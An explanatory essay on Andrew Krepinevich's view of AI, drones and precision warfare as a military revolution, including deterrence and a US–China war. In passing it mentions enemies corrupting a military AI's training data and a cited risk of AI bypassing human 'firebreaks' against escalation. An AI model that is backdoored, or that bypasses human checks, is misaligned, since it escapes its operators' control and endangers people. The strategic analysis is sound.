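# Andrew Krepinevich on AI and autonomous systems as the next military revolution

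## What does Krepinevich mean by a military revolution, and why does he expect another?

Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr. is an American defence analyst who has spent more than thirty years studying military revolutions, which are changes in the character of war that make those who exploit them far more effective, beyond what improving their existing forces would achieve. He graduated from West Point, took a doctorate at Harvard and served 21 years in the US Army. Late in his army career he joined the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon think tank under Andrew Marshall that weighed the long-term military prospects of the United States against those of its rivals. He then led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence research institute in Washington, until 2016. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, lists him as a senior fellow, and CNAS's biography *Dr.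 Andrew F. Krepinevich, Jr* names him as president of Solarium, a defence consulting firm.

Krepinevich treats the subject most fully in *The Origins of Victory* (Yale University Press, 2023). He argues that the way the United States fought Iraq in 1991 has spread to its rivals, and that another military revolution may be starting before the last one is over. Both claims depend on a definition of military revolution that he developed in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on the ideas of the Soviet General Staff.

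### The Soviet origin of the idea

In the second half of the 1970s, Marshall's office noticed that Soviet officers were writing about a coming upheaval in conventional war. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published text of a 1992 Pentagon assessment, Marshall recalled that the Americans were building the technology while the Soviets were doing the theorising about where it would lead. Since the Soviets seemed worried, his office concluded that further American investment would be useful partly because it would worry them more.

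Soviet theorists' central concept was the reconnaissance-strike complex, which joined sensors, communications, command and guided weapons in one system so that a force could find distant targets and hit them quickly. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that such complexes could raise the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude", in a passage that Rocky Mountain Navy's *A disruptive path to victory in The Origins of Victory* (2024) reproduces. Conventional weapons would then come close to weapons of mass destruction in their effect. The theorists expected the line between front and rear to disappear, so that the only distinction left would be whether something was worth hitting.

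Marshall asked Krepinevich to find out whether the Russians were right. The two men began discussing the question in December 1990, as American forces gathered in the Persian Gulf. By 24 January 1991, during the air campaign against Iraq, they were asking how anyone would recognise a new blitzkrieg. The assessment circulated in July 1992. Marshall summed it up as agreeing with the Russians, but Krepinevich's text is more guarded and leaves open how many of their premises Americans should accept.

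Krepinevich adopted the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" but soon regretted it, because readers concluded that the technology itself was the revolution. The Pentagon switched to "revolution in military affairs", and Krepinevich settled on "military revolution".

### Four ingredients

In *Cavalry to Computer*, an article for *The National Interest*, Krepinevich (1994) gave the definition of a military revolution that he has used ever since. It has four elements: new technology, its incorporation into a significant number of military systems, new operational concepts (descriptions of how forces would fight with those systems) and the reorganisation of forces to suit. Together they produce a gain in effectiveness that is "often an order of magnitude or greater", and all four are required.

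Gunpowder shows how little a new technology changes on its own. Roger Bacon had a recipe in 1267, and cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years later. For almost another century, however, besieged cities still surrendered mainly because they ran out of supplies. That changed in the 1420s. Founders had learned to make longer barrels, which threw shot faster and straighter, and cheaper iron had cut the cost of a cannon by about a third. Armies formed siege trains to move and serve the guns, and defenders who could no longer trust their castle walls had to reorganise to fight in the open. Krepinevich dates the revolution from this decade, some 150 years after Bacon's recipe.

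In his 1992 assessment, Krepinevich also treats as a distinct outcome the case where both sides adopt a new weapon and war changes, but neither gains an advantage. In the American Civil War, both armies had rifled muskets but kept the close formations of Napoleon's day, with dreadful results at Fredericksburg and Gettysburg. In 1940, by contrast, the German army gained an advantage because it had found the right concept before its enemies did. This is why his later work stresses what he calls disruptive innovation, a military's effort to replace the existing way of fighting instead of improving its performance within it.

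Krepinevich argued in 1994 that a military change can take ten or twenty years and still be a revolution. He had raised the objection that such a slow change is simply evolution, and answered that the speed of the transition doesn't matter. Technical and tactical changes accumulate, much as water cools gradually until it reaches its freezing point. Then, over a fairly short period, soldiers recognise that their measures of effectiveness (the standards they use to judge a force, such as weight of gunfire) no longer predict who will win.

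The analogy is a good one, but nobody knows in advance where war's equivalent of the freezing point lies. Krepinevich had also changed his position slightly. In 1992 he identified the revolution with the magnitude of the change. Two years later he identified it with the recognition of the change, which depends on what officers believe and often comes with a defeat, though he points out that navies accepted steel hulls and turbines without a war to persuade them. The argument over where to draw the line continues. In the October 2026 podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026) discussed what makes such a revolution revolutionary.

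### Precision warfare and the Gulf War

The revolution that Marshall and Krepinevich were looking for in 1991 was precision warfare, in which networked sensors find targets at long range and guided weapons hit them. That year's American-led campaign against Iraq combined guided bombs and missiles with stealth aircraft, linked by an early battle network. *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (Overy, 2024), a review of the book by a historian of the Second World War, cites Krepinevich's figures on guided weapons. Only 10 per cent of the bombs and missiles the Americans used in 1991 were precision guided, but these did some 85 per cent of the damage. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the guided share had risen to 60 per cent.

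Taken at face value, the 1991 figures mean that the average guided weapon did about fifty times as much damage as the average unguided one. Some of that gap must come from the choice of targets, since commanders were unlikely to use scarce guided bombs on targets of little value. But even if target choice explains a large part of the gap, the remaining gain is still roughly the order of magnitude that the definition requires.

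Krepinevich argued at the time that the Gulf War was not a revolution. In *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, he observed that American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or created major new kinds of unit. They had dropped roughly nine thousand laser-guided bombs, about as many as in the Linebacker air operations over Southeast Asia in 1972. He compared the war to Cambrai in November 1917, when nearly five hundred British tanks, working with aircraft, broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but the generals had no plan for what to do next. By that analogy, he thought the precision revolution had reached a stage comparable to the early 1920s. The 1992 assessment had listed remaining weaknesses: the Americans had needed almost six months to integrate their systems, they struggled to hit mobile Scud missile launchers, and they often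 could not tell what their bombs had destroyed.

The book gives the Gulf War more importance. Muhammad (2024), in a review of *The Origins of Victory*, describes Desert Storm as the culmination of the American shift to precision. According to the Hudson Institute's notice for a 2023 event with Krepinevich, *The Origins of Victory*, the United States introduced the revolution in that war. The two judgements are compatible if the revolution first appeared in 1991 and matured later, and the jump in the share of guided weapons by 2003 supports that reading. Still, Krepinevich wrote the definition and needed years of hindsight to date the revolution he was living through, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of the next one.

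### Why the monopoly could not last

Krepinevich calls a regime mature once at least two major powers have mastered it. He never expected the American lead to be permanent. He warned in 1994 that "monopolies are transient" and that Washington would have little hope of keeping information technology from others, because it was getting cheaper and came largely from commercial firms. In *Maritime Warfare in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime*, Krepinevich (2014) wrote that no competitor in history had kept an important new military technology to itself.

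A second owner of a reconnaissance-strike complex matters because the United States had grown used to shipping its forces to the edge of the enemy's territory and building them up in safety. According to the 2014 study, the Navy, for example, treated its bases and coastal waters as sanctuaries and flew carrier aircraft whose striking range was little greater than in the Second World War. An opponent with its own complex can find those bases and ships and hit them from a long way off. Strategists call this anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), which means using long-range sensors and weapons to keep an enemy's forces out of a region or make it too dangerous for them to operate there.

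When both sides can do it, their zones overlap and create a no man's land in which surface ships survive only briefly. Krepinevich's model is the Mediterranean in the Second World War, where land-based bombers could easily find and badly damage either side's ships. With modern sensors and missiles, he told Breaking Defense, "the oceans may shrink to Mediterranean size". The fight then depends on scouting (finding, identifying and tracking the enemy's forces) and counter-scouting (stopping the enemy from doing the same). A side that succeeds at counter-scouting can move ships back into waters that would otherwise be fatal. A guided weapon can be as accurate at a thousand miles as at ten, but the longer-range weapon costs far more, so only the richest powers can threaten many distant moving targets.

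In 2014 Krepinevich had no doubt that such a regime would come, and thought it might take another decade or two. By the time of the book he judged that it was arriving. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book in Diplomatic Courier (*Targeting Victory in a Time of Change*), understands it to argue that precision warfare has already matured and that China, and arguably to a lesser degree Russia, now has it. Overy considers the American lead "slender at best", as far as anyone can judge. That caveat matters because, as Krepinevich conceded in 2014, two major naval powers had not fought each other for some seventy years, and the data from smaller wars since then were meager and possibly misleading. The weapons have clearly spread, but any claim about how two complexes would fare against each other is an inference.

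### The long trend, and the revolution after this one

Krepinevich also sets precision warfare in a longer sequence. Abid, in a review of *The Origins of Victory*, lists the four periods of disruptive change that he traces from the middle of the nineteenth century:

- the railway, rifle and telegraph;
- the naval revolution that he names after the British admiral Jackie Fisher, with its fast battleships, torpedoes and submarines;
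- the mechanised forces, aircraft and radar of the years between the world wars;
- precision warfare.

In all of these cases, speed, range, scouting and accuracy become more important relative to armour and volume of fire. In the first case, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog*, Prussia used railways to mobilise faster and the telegraph to direct its troops, while better small arms let infantry hit from farther away. Stavridis, a retired admiral, notes in his review of *The Origins of Victory* that Fisher preferred speed to armour. Krepinevich links the trend to the spread of war into new settings (under the sea, in the air, in space and across the electromagnetic spectrum), where a force that moves fast and sees far has the advantage.

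Nuclear weapons are the exception to the trend. They were a revolution in firepower, so destructive that a near miss was usually enough, and in Krepinevich's account they made war between their owners self-defeating as a tool of policy. Abid quotes him calling them a "unique departure". One exception in five is a lot for a trend, and his earlier work also complicates it. In the 2014 study he suggested that armour and damage control on warships might be worth more in a mature regime, because long-range missiles are scarce and a tough ship uses up more of them. Armour has been losing value for a century and a half, but could regain some for reasons of cost. The trend is best taken as a summary of what has usually worked, which is useful for deciding what to ask about a new weapon but much weaker as a prediction.

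Krepinevich expects another revolution because of this history and the state of technology. Artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and several other fields are advancing at once, and more than one great power will have access to most of them. In 1992 he suggested that faster technological change could shorten the interval between revolutions. If it does, the next revolution may begin while militaries are still absorbing precision warfare, and they would have to fight in the present regime while competing to master the new one.

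Krepinevich concludes firmly that the world "is in a period of disruptive change in the character of warfare", as Rocky Mountain Navy quotes the book. He is much more tentative about the next revolution. Abid writes that he "speculates" about it, and the Hudson Institute's notice uses the word "prospect". His definition gives him reason to be careful, because promising technologies are only one of the four elements it requires.

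Overy complains that Krepinevich never makes clear whether the new applications amount to another revolution or an extension of the existing one. The ambiguity goes back to the Soviet writers, who predicted a single revolution in two stages, the first based on information systems and long-range guided weapons and the second on lasers, particle beams and robotics.

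## What does he think AI and autonomous systems would change in war?

Krepinevich expects AI mainly to make precision warfare faster. AI is the first technology he surveys in "Disruptive Technologies: Catching the Wave", the fourth chapter of *The Origins of Victory*. Rocky Mountain Navy infers that he submitted the text in late 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The wars since then are therefore a fair test of his forecast.

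### Speed, sensors, swarms and cyber operations

The "kill chain" is the military term for the steps from identifying a target, through striking it, to checking the damage. Krepinevich stresses the need to shorten it, according to unsigned notes on *The Origins of Victory* for a course at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies. A missile launcher that can drive away ten minutes after firing will escape a force that needs eleven minutes to find and hit it. AI can speed up the steps in which people study images, identify what they show and choose a weapon.

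Much of the saving would come from sorting sensor data, because satellites and drones collect far more imagery than analysts can watch. Krepinevich's examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, and Sentient, a system at the agency that runs American spy satellites. He also cites AlphaGo and Pluribus, programs that beat leading human players at Go and poker. Poker is the closer match to war, since players hide their cards and bluff. But unlike war, poker has fixed rules, and a program can practise millions of hands.

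A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so they don't each need a pilot. According to Muhammad, Krepinevich suggests that a swarm could combine scouting, command and strike, which would make it a small reconnaissance-strike complex. Of the uses he describes, this one has the best claim to be a new way of fighting. A swarm that makes its own decisions might keep operating after the enemy jams its link to headquarters, and it could still do its job after losing many of its drones. Muhammad complains that the chapter never mentions robotics, which is hard to reconcile with how much it discusses drones unless he means ground robots.

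Krepinevich also expects AI to speed up cyber operations and, according to Abid, warns that militaries without AI risk a substantial disadvantage. Once one side can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, human defenders working alone will be too slow.

### What could go wrong with the machines

Two of the weaknesses he names are corrupted data and "artificial stupidity". A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, so an enemy who tampers with those examples can change how the system behaves without touching its code. Artificial stupidity describes the blunders of a system that does well in tests but then fails on a case any person would get right.

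He also worries that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its conclusions. In Abid's summary, this opacity makes AI both more valuable and more dangerous. An answer that no analyst could have reached may be very useful, but analysts can't easily check it. These weaknesses reduce the main benefit, because the time officers spend checking the machine's answers offsets some of the time it saves.

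The one clear view on human control that Abid attributes to Krepinevich is that automating strike systems such as drones lowers the threshold for starting a conflict. Neither Abid nor the course notes attribute to him a rule about which decisions a person must keep. In the AI failures they draw from the book, the tool makes mistakes, is deceived by an enemy or produces results nobody can explain. None involves a system that resists its operators or pursues aims of its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, comes closer to that problem. It lists risks including accidents, miscalculation by machines and AI that bypasses the human "firebreaks" that might otherwise stop an escalation.

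### Why the order of arrival matters

Krepinevich treats AI as one of several technologies that change one another's value. For example, AI that speeds up decisions is worth much more to a force that also has faster weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. In a made-up example, a target is 1,000 kilometres away and AI cuts the time a headquarters needs to approve a strike from twenty minutes to one. An ordinary cruise missile takes a little over an hour to get there, so the total time falls from about 87 minutes to 68. A hypersonic missile takes about ten minutes, so the total falls from 30 minutes to 11.

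The course notes list other combinations that interest him: 3D printing with hypersonic missiles, quantum computing with AI and code-breaking, and synthetic biology with large data sets and automated laboratories. New strengths also bring new weaknesses. For example, an army that prints spare parts near the front may need fewer supply convoys, but an enemy who gains access to the design files could ruin the parts.

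The order in which these technologies mature could decide whether attackers or defenders benefit. In the book's history of aircraft carriers, carrier warfare at first favoured the attacker, but the balance moved towards defence once navies had better radar and could coordinate their fighters. Something similar could happen with drone swarms and directed-energy weapons, the lasers and microwave weapons that might disable drones at a low cost per shot. Attackers would have an advantage for a time if cheap swarms matured first, but swarms may never matter much if directed-energy weapons are ready before them. A forecast for AI alone is therefore almost meaningless, which helps explain why Krepinevich declines to make precise predictions.

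### Deterrence under pressure

He also sees dangers beyond the battlefield. Krepinevich (2019) argued in *The Eroding Balance of Terror*, a Foreign Affairs essay, that deterrence was weakening, and he returned to the argument in the book's fifth chapter. A state can deter a rival by convincing it that an attack would fail (denial) or that attacking would bring it more harm than gain (punishment).

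Both become harder when leaders have less time to decide. If fast missiles sit close to their targets, a government may keep its forces on constant alert and let junior commanders release weapons. That could strengthen deterrence, but it also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, and a rival who fears such a launch may decide that striking first is safer. Cyberweapons make striking first more tempting still, because blinding an enemy's warning and command systems would make a surprise attack easier. Krepinevich mentions speculation that Israel did this in 2007, when Syrian air defences never fired at the non-stealthy aircraft bombing a reactor site. He expects AI to speed up cyber operations, which would weaken deterrence by making this kind of attack more tempting.

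Inexperience is another source of danger. No great-power war has tested weapons that rely on AI and robotics, so two rival governments could each expect to win one. Krepinevich thinks political leaders are especially prone to this mistake, because over-optimism helped many of them gain power. He also draws on prospect theory, the finding that people run greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. In 1941 Japan regarded its conquests in Asia as its own and saw the American embargo as an attempt to take them away, while the United States still judged its losses against the situation before those conquests. Both sides therefore felt they were facing a loss and accepted a higher risk of war.

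Punishment also depends on identifying the attacker, but attacks on satellites, computer networks and undersea cables are hard to trace quickly, and many states can carry them out. Krepinevich thinks AI might eventually help to identify attackers, which would make the threat of retaliation credible again. Small groups are harder to deter. He calls their growing power the "democratization of destruction", and in *The Decline of Deterrence*, his report for the Hudson Institute, he observed that some of them want destruction for its own sake and have no economy or population to threaten in return, so they can be deterred only by denial. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that such groups will use AI for fairly simple attacks, and argues that the ability to choose victims precisely will matter more than the scale of the damage.

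Krepinevich wants strategists to picture escalation as a web of crossing paths instead of a ladder with nuclear war on the top rungs. He thinks the web is more accurate because an attack in space or cyberspace could provoke a response somewhere else.

Abid finds the argument weak. She points out that fear of nuclear weapons still restrains India and Pakistan, and has kept the war in Ukraine local despite American support for Kyiv. Her examples show that nuclear deterrence has held between major powers, but they offer little evidence about deterring cyberattacks or terrorist groups, and a record of peace cannot show how close those powers came to nuclear war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. Krepinevich is less exposed to that criticism than many, because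 most of his case rests on three rival nuclear powers, short warning times and overconfident leaders, which would remain even if AI disappointed everyone.

### Overy's two objections

Krepinevich's test for a military revolution is whether the old measures of effectiveness still predict who will win. This test answers Overy's complaint that Krepinevich leaves the next revolution's status unclear. A shorter kill chain leaves those measures in place, because range, accuracy and scouting still decide the fight and one side does better at them. By that standard, most of the uses Krepinevich describes for AI extend precision warfare. Swarms could be a real break if the number of machines a side could lose and still fight came to matter more than the quality of each one. Overy doubts whether even robot armies and laser weapons would count as disruptive.

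Overy's other objection is that real wars have not gone the way the book describes. Krepinevich stresses speed and surprise, but Russia used drones, hypersonic missiles and modern aircraft in Ukraine, and the war soon became a slow, hard fight with infantry, artillery and tanks. In December 2024, Overy wrote that talk of precise strikes in Gaza and Lebanon was "at best a euphemism" when 44,000 people had died. Neither Russia nor Israel had won quickly or clearly. He expects any major war to bring the technical failures, incompetence and surprises that Clausewitz called friction.

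Krepinevich can account for the war in Ukraine. Both armies there have sensors, drones and guided weapons, and he had long predicted that two such forces would create a no man's land between them. The book also considers attrition as one way of fighting in a mature regime. Gaza is harder for him to explain, because the war dragged on even though Hamas had nothing comparable to Israel's sensors and guided weapons. He could reasonably reply that he is writing about general war between advanced militaries, but then mastering a military revolution may be of limited use in many of the wars that states actually fight.

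Surprise did reappear after Overy wrote. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy long-range bombers, and Israeli special forces launched drones from inside Iran against its air defences. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, credits the planners' ingenuity and daring more than the drones. Each attack was also a single operation, and under Krepinevich's definition a military revolution must bring a gain that changes whole campaigns.

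### The drone war and the four ingredients

The war in Ukraine easily meets the first two of his four requirements, new technology and its spread into many military systems. The typical weapon is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using its camera. Davis (2025) writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year, and that a single firm makes more than 30,000 a month. By comparison, all American factories together produce 50,000 heavy artillery shells a month.

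Estimates of the damage drones cause are high but imprecise. *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* (Salinas and LeVay, 2025) gives a range of 60 to 70 per cent both for the share of casualties that drones cause and for their share of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Those are different quantities, so the casualty figure in particular needs caution. Davis cites reports that such drones account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks.

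Wirtz quotes an estimate by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that ten drones at $500 each can immobilise a $10 million tank, which costs 2,000 times as much as the drones. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 drones. Even if only one in ten succeeds, that makes 13 hits. This comparison leaves out the cost of the pilots and assumes that a drone hit does as much damage as a Javelin.

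AI plays a smaller part in the war than the phrase "drone and AI revolution" implies. The TFL-1, a module that costs between $150 and $620, lets a drone complete the last moments of its attack after jamming cuts off the pilot, according to Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*. Other software helps spot and track vehicles, but most of it runs on ground stations because drone batteries are too weak for heavy computing. So far the war provides much better evidence about cheap guided weapons than about autonomous swarms.

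New operational concepts, the third requirement, are only partly in place. Davis explains the problem with two mathematical models. Frederick Lanchester's, from the First World War, describes armies that fire continuously at each other. Fighting strength in this model equals the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers, so doubling the army quadruples its strength and commanders should concentrate their forces. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, found that missiles follow a different rule because they arrive in salvos:

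ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to sink one ship

If ten ships can each shoot down three missiles and survive one hit but not two, a salvo of thirty accurate missiles sinks none of them, while a salvo of fifty sinks all ten. Small differences in firepower can therefore decide a battle, and the side that shoots first may leave the other unable to fire back. The model gives some support to Krepinevich's fear of pressure to strike first, even between forces with no nuclear weapons.

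Davis treats drones as salvo weapons. Troops who gather within range attract more drones, but an army still needs large numbers of troops to take and hold ground. He proposes that troops stay dispersed, suppress the enemy's drones, gather briefly for the assault and then scatter again. This is the beginning of an operational concept, but neither army has used it to restore movement to the front.

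Reorganisation, the last requirement, has started at the lowest levels. Ukrainian infantry squads now use drones to do the kind of work that air force pilots once did. Salinas and LeVay propose a platoon with a nine-soldier drone squad for the American army, but the idea has not yet been put into practice. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid adoption of AI that the Pentagon wants.

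Steckler also writes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are reshaping battlefields in the Middle East. According to Carnegie AI Safety, Iranian Shahed drones aimed at the Strait of Hormuz hurt the United States in the 2026 war with Iran. That looks like a low-cost form of anti-access/area denial, and so like the existing regime spreading to a poorer power. This example doesn't refute Krepinevich's earlier claim that only rich states can threaten many distant moving targets, because the strait is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest and ships there are easy to find.

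### Revolution or next phase?

Salinas and LeVay have no doubt that drones are a revolution. They compare them to the arquebus, an early gun that was slow and unreliable until Spain combined it with pikemen in a formation called the tercio. But their standard is stricter than Krepinevich's. They exclude railways, rifles, blitzkrieg and carrier warfare, all of which he counts as revolutionary, because in their view these worked within existing military frameworks. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Wirtz quotes, argues that an age of "precise mass" has begun, in which huge numbers of uncrewed systems will largely define war.

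Wirtz sees drones as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, and expects the advantage drones give to be brief. He can imagine a force with good jamming and drone-hunting drones breaking through before the defender's drones had much effect. Reports from the front already indicate that drones do better alongside artillery, which suppresses air defences and disrupts jamming. The pseudonymous writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), in *The Drone and AI Delusion*, accuses technologists of mistaking "tactical disruption for strategic transformation".

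Krepinevich can easily answer the objection that any advantage would be brief, since he thinks every military monopoly is temporary. The objection that the disruption is merely tactical is more serious. Drones may have cut the cost of destroying a tank by an order of magnitude, but nobody has yet turned that into a comparable gain across a campaign. On his own terms, the war in Ukraine so far resembles the American Civil War, because both sides have the new weapon but neither has developed an operational concept for using it.

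Almost any result would be compatible with this reply. He could explain a quick victory by saying that one side had mastered the revolution, and a stalemate by saying that both sides had the technology. The course notes suggest a fairer test. His argument would be weaker if armour, mass and volume of fire kept beating speed, range, scouting and precision in major wars. Armour has done badly in Ukraine, as he would expect. But volume of fire has done very well because cheap drones are both accurate and numerous, whereas in the long historical trend he describes, accuracy was a substitute for volume.

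## Which military does he think is best placed, and how might a US–China contest go?

Krepinevich treats China as the most serious challenger to the United States, but he does not name a winner. The Hudson Institute wrote in its notice for the 2023 event that he studies four historic militaries "for clues as to the winner's identity". They are Fisher's Royal Navy, the German army between the world wars, the US Navy that developed the carrier force and the US Air Force that rebuilt itself after Vietnam. According to the course notes, he thinks their leaders had a clear vision and stayed in post long enough to carry it out, and their exercises were hard enough to expose mistakes. He also credits all four with adopting new measures of effectiveness, hedging while the technology was unsettled and fielding new forces faster than their rivals.

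He finds few of the traits on this list in today's American military. The notes contain no matching assessment of China, and a low American score is only dangerous if another military scores higher. China would probably do well on some items. In *Archipelagic Defense 2.0*, a report for the Hudson Institute, Krepinevich (2023) describes a Chinese military that has worked for years on one specific problem, how to keep American forces out of a war near its coast. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't tell whether its exercises expose mistakes.

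He calls China "Job 1" for American planners, partly for economic reasons. In the Second World War the United States had a far larger economy than Germany and Japan combined and was allied with the British Empire and the Soviet Union, but it has neither advantage against China.

Russia comes lower on his list. *Protracted Great-Power War* (Krepinevich 2020) paired China and Russia as the two great powers trying to overturn the existing order, and called for new defences in eastern Europe as well as the Pacific. His later writing on Asia treats Russia mainly as a country that might help China. He does repeat Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but the remark is evidence of little more than Russian ambition, and Overy thinks the prediction unlikely.

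### Being first and being fast

One of Krepinevich's four models, Britain before the First World War, won from second place, although he warns that "silver medals are not awarded to those who come in second" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon). France led the way with torpedo boats, submarines and fast cruisers for raiding trade. Britain had the greater industrial capacity, so Fisher could let others experiment and then build better ships more quickly. He advised the navy to put off ordering a ship "to the very last hour", as Duke University's *Guest Book Review* (2024) quotes him, and he called the rush that followed "plunging".

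A first mover gains by creating a new way of war before its rivals can respond, while a second mover gains by using greater speed and resources to overtake the pioneer. Suppose a pioneer builds five ships of a new type each year, and a rival starts three years later but builds fifteen a year. The rival draws level eighteen months after it starts building. By then the pioneer has had four and a half years of superiority, and the value of that lead depends on whether it could start and finish a war in that time.

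Krepinevich's warning about silver medals makes sense if "first" means the first to master a new way of fighting, which is how he usually puts it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships. Japan and the United States gained the advantage by turning it into a mobile airfield.

### How he thinks China would fight

Krepinevich reads Chinese doctrine as a plan to break the connections that hold an opponent's forces together. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees modern war as a collision between "operational systems", each with parts for reconnaissance, command, strike, support and the fight for control of information. The PLA would attack the parts of the opponent's system that the rest depend on, an approach it calls systems-destruction warfare. An American missile is of little use without a satellite or radar to find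 its target, and ships that lose contact with headquarters can no longer fight as a fleet.

The attack would probably begin in space and cyberspace, with jamming and malware. Missiles would then hit air bases, ports, aircraft carriers and missile defences. The PLA would prefer to strike first because much of China's economy lies along the coast, where American ships and aircraft could reach it.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, shares this reading. In an interview with Strategic Studies Quarterly he called systems-destruction warfare "central to the Chinese theory of victory" in high-technology war. His agreement is not fully independent, because Krepinevich thanks him in the 2023 report for his insights. Krepinevich also relies heavily on the Pentagon's annual reports on China and on studies by RAND, an American research institute. These are serious sources, but they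 describe what Chinese officers want to do and can't show how well the officers would do it.

The next stage is intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI is central to command, sensing and weapons. Krepinevich writes that the PLA began discussing it in 2019, believing that war was moving from a contest of systems to a contest of algorithms. If both sides have similar satellites and missiles, the advantage goes to the side whose software turns data into good decisions faster. The PLA is therefore developing automated command systems and drones that can both scout and strike. It also wants to use AI to influence what enemy leaders and populations believe, to achieve "mind dominance".

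Algorithms are harder to compare than missiles because a government can count an opponent's launchers from space but can't inspect the opponent's software. Neither side will know whose software is better until they fight, which adds to the danger of overconfidence that Krepinevich describes in his work on deterrence.

### Islands in a no man's land

China has roughly 1,000 ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres and another 500 that can fly farther, according to Pentagon figures cited in *Dilemmas of Deterrence*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Krepinevich thinks the no man's land between US and Chinese forces in the western Pacific could be hundreds or even thousands of miles wide. Space could also become a no man's land if each side destroys the other's satellites.

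According to the course notes, Krepinevich thinks a force could get across by winning the scouting contest, waiting until the enemy has used up its long-range weapons, opening a front somewhere else or accepting heavy losses. None of these options is attractive, so he would rather have the defenders in place before a war starts.

That is the idea behind Archipelagic Defense, an operational concept he proposed in the Foreign Affairs article *How to Deter China* (2015) and has since revised. It covers the First Island Chain, which runs from the Kuril Islands through Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines to the Malay Peninsula. According to a summary in Breaking Defense (2018), it aims to help Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines resist Chinese pressure, to deter an attack and, as a last resort, to defeat one.

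The concept turns anti-access/area denial against China. PLA planners believe they need superiority in the air, at sea and in information before they can invade an island. The defenders only have to deny China that superiority, which would be far less expensive than winning it themselves. Ground troops on the islands would fire anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, while irregular units in Taiwan and the Philippines would use guided rockets and mortars against any troops who landed. Aircraft, submarines and long-range missiles would form a mobile reserve to help whichever part of the chain came under attack. American forces would gradually move to permanent bases in the region, and their officers would practise acting on a commander's general intent in case communications failed.

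*Toward a Western Pacific Defense Concept*, a chapter published by AEI, another Washington think tank, builds on Krepinevich's proposal. But two parts of his 2023 version are in tension. He assumes that China and the United States will treat each other's homelands as partly off limits, to avoid nuclear escalation. He also wants to threaten important targets deep inside China and to protect bases by "striking the archer", which means destroying launchers before they fire. Many of those launchers are on the Chinese mainland. A coalition could hold the deeper strikes in reserve as a threat, but strikes to protect bases can't wait. If it left the launchers alone, it would have to shoot down the missiles one at a time.

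### The Big One

Archipelagic Defense is a plan for defeating China's first attempt at a quick victory. Krepinevich says it offers no concept for a protracted war, which he defined in 2020 as lasting at least eighteen months and in 2023 as lasting more than nine months. He discussed protracted war in *The Big One* (2023), an essay for Foreign Affairs. American strategists usually imagine three outcomes: China takes Taiwan quickly, a coalition drives it back, or the war goes nuclear. He adds a fourth, a long conventional war, which he considers "perhaps likely".

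Krepinevich's argument starts with nuclear weapons. China had about 400 warheads by the estimate he used in 2023, against roughly 3,750 for the United States, but enough of China's would survive an American attack to destroy American society in return. Fear of nuclear retaliation could therefore restrain both sides throughout a war. He points out that the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, that Israel didn't use them in 1973, and that Russia hadn't used them in Ukraine when he wrote.

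These cases are weaker support than they appear, because in each the country that held back was fighting an enemy without nuclear weapons. A war between the United States and China would be, as Krepinevich says, the first between two great nuclear powers. His optimism is also hard to reconcile with his claim that deterrence is eroding. He admits that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are. Sinking a submarine that carries nuclear missiles or attacking a satellite that watches for nuclear launches might cross one. The argument is more convincing as a conditional claim that if such a war stayed non-nuclear, it could last a very long time.

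A war between the United States and China could be long because the quick ways to win are too dangerous. Germany destroyed France's ability to fight in six weeks in 1940, but a country with nuclear weapons might use them if it faced that kind of defeat. Wearing down its armed forces carries a similar risk. Krepinevich therefore expects both sides to rely mainly on exhaustion, which means cutting off the enemy's trade, fuel and industry until it loses the will to continue. His model is the Union's blockade of the Confederacy. In the 2020 report he adds that governments find long wars hard to stop because they want a victory large enough to justify their losses. He also cites the China analyst Lonnie Henley, who thinks the Communist Party could not risk accepting defeat after rousing the public for war.

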